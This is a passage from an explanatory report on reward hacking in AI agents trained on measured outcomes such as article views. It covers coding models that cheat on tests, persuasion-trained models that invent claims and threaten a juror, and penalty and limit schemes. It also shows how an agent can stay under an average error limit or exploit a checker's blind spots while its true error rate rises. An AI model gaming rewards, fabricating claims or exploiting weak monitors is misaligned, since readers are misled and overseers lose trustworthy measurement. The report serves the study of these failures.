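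The remedy that worked was a sentence in the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models trained this way still cheated on the tests, but they scored about as well in the other scenarios as models that had never cheated. The usual explanation is that the model doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

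They also tried to give the model this view of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as useful for finding flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that weren't trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So even if an agent gives good answers about journalistic ethics, a publisher can't assume it will stay honest elsewhere.

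Other evidence on how far habits spread is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes an early sign of cheating in coding that appeared about 45 training steps before a rise in bad answers to unrelated questions. If this holds elsewhere, a developer could stop training before that rise. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), however, the habit was tied to the prompt, as two models cheated nearly every time with a special sentence in the training prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it.

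The most relevant evidence for agents that write is from the courtroom game. Without further training, Wei and colleagues' models also invented more claims when selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice. So an agent trained to win readers with one kind of text may also invent claims in another kind. It is much less certain that exaggerated headlines would lead to sabotage, because the coding models had explicit hints that they were cheating, whereas an agent that rounds up a death toll has none.

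The remedy from coding also fits publishing poorly. A developer can safely declare cheating acceptable while training a coding agent, because a cheating program in a test environment harms nobody. But an agent that learns from real readers would be publishing false stories to them during training.

### Putting a limit on errors

Most proposed remedies keep the measured result as the target and add a condition. If R is the reward from views and C is 1 when an article contains a serious error and 0 otherwise, the developer's problem becomes

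maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the highest error rate the publisher will accept. In training, the developer usually replaces this with a single reward,

R − λ × C

where λ is the price of an error, measured in views. The developer can fix λ in advance, or raise it whenever errors exceed the limit and lower it when they fall below.

Suppose the agent can write in two styles:

| | Careful | Sensational |
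|---|---|---|
| Views per article | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Articles with a serious error | 2% | 10% |

Without a penalty for errors, the agent learns the sensational style, which averages 300 more views per article but also 0.08 more errors. The two styles score equally when the penalty is 300 ÷ 0.08, or 3,750 views per error. With a penalty of 5,000 views, careful articles score 900 on average and sensational ones 800, so the agent learns to be careful.

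If the publisher instead limits the average, for example by accepting errors in 3% of articles, the agent can meet the limit and still write one article in eight sensationally. To prevent this, the publisher needs a rule that applies to every article, such as a program that holds back any text with a figure that isn't in the source. That program would have caught the wrong death toll but not the silicone watch case.

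Both approaches depend on the checker. Suppose it finds every error in careful articles but only half the errors in sensational ones, where they are harder to spot. With a penalty of 5,000 views, sensational articles then score 1,050, and the agent goes back to writing them. Under the 3% limit, the agent can make a third of its articles sensational and appear to comply, while the true error rate is 4.7%.

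### What penalties caught in the courtroom game

Wei and colleagues tested this remedy. They defined 11 types of misconduct, such as false information, threats and impersonating an authority, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type that a judge model detected in a game. Over 200 training steps, the number of types detected per game fell by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one.

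With penalties, the models lost much of the gain in persuasion. The increase in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter over the course of training, compared with roughly 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger without penalties. The best compromise came from first training the models to imitate 614 games in which GPT-5.4-mini had argued without misconduct. Misconduct then fell by 72.1% and 60.5% in the two models, and persuasion improved by 31.0% and 48.5%.

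The penalty worked better against pressure and threats than against false or distorted claims. The formula may be part of the reason. It penalises each type of misconduct only once per game, so invented claims after the first add no penalty. The gain from a type of misconduct also still outweighs the penalty whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Penalising each invented claim would fix the first problem.

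The same model also acted as the juror, set the penalties and measured the results. As in the earlier experiments with model judges, some of the improvement could come from learning what this judge overlooks.

Instructions alone did much less. A prompt that defined every permitted and forbidden strategy reduced misconduct by 6.2% and 13.8% before training, but the benefit faded as persuasion training continued. The models still used forbidden strategies even when their written reasoning identified them as forbidden. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed their misconduct per game.

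### Harms that have no measure

A condition can restrain only behaviour that someone has defined and can detect. If the agent loses reward for false figures, it can switch to misleading headlines, selective quotation or true stories that leave a false impression. El and Zou accept that individual tests will never cover every kind of harm.

A penalty for drifting away from an approved version of the agent, like the one in AdLlama's training, offers some protection against harms nobody has thought of. But El and Zou cite work in which such a penalty reduced performance as well as misbehaviour. The penalty also can't distinguish a post that reports 78 deaths from one that reports 80, since the two texts are almost identical.

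People can notice problems that no test covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the A/B tests look good. Human review works for flattery, which anyone can see in a few conversations, but less well for a slow loss of readers' trust, because an editor can't tell from reading today's articles whether subscriptions will fall next year.

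When people disagree about an outcome, the publisher has to choose a rule and defend it. Milli and colleagues tried one in a variation of their re-ranking, which ordered tweets by the reader's own ratings and broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The rule depends on a judgement that hostility is bad, and some readers will want a newspaper to carry angry posts about injustice.

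Even a well-defined limit on a rare harm is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent libels somebody in fewer than one article in 10,000, a publisher would need about 30,000 articles with no libel. At 50 articles a day, that takes more than a year and a half, and the agent would have to stay unchanged throughout. Having an editor approve every article that accuses a named person is much easier, because a program can find most of the names and nobody has to estimate the risk.
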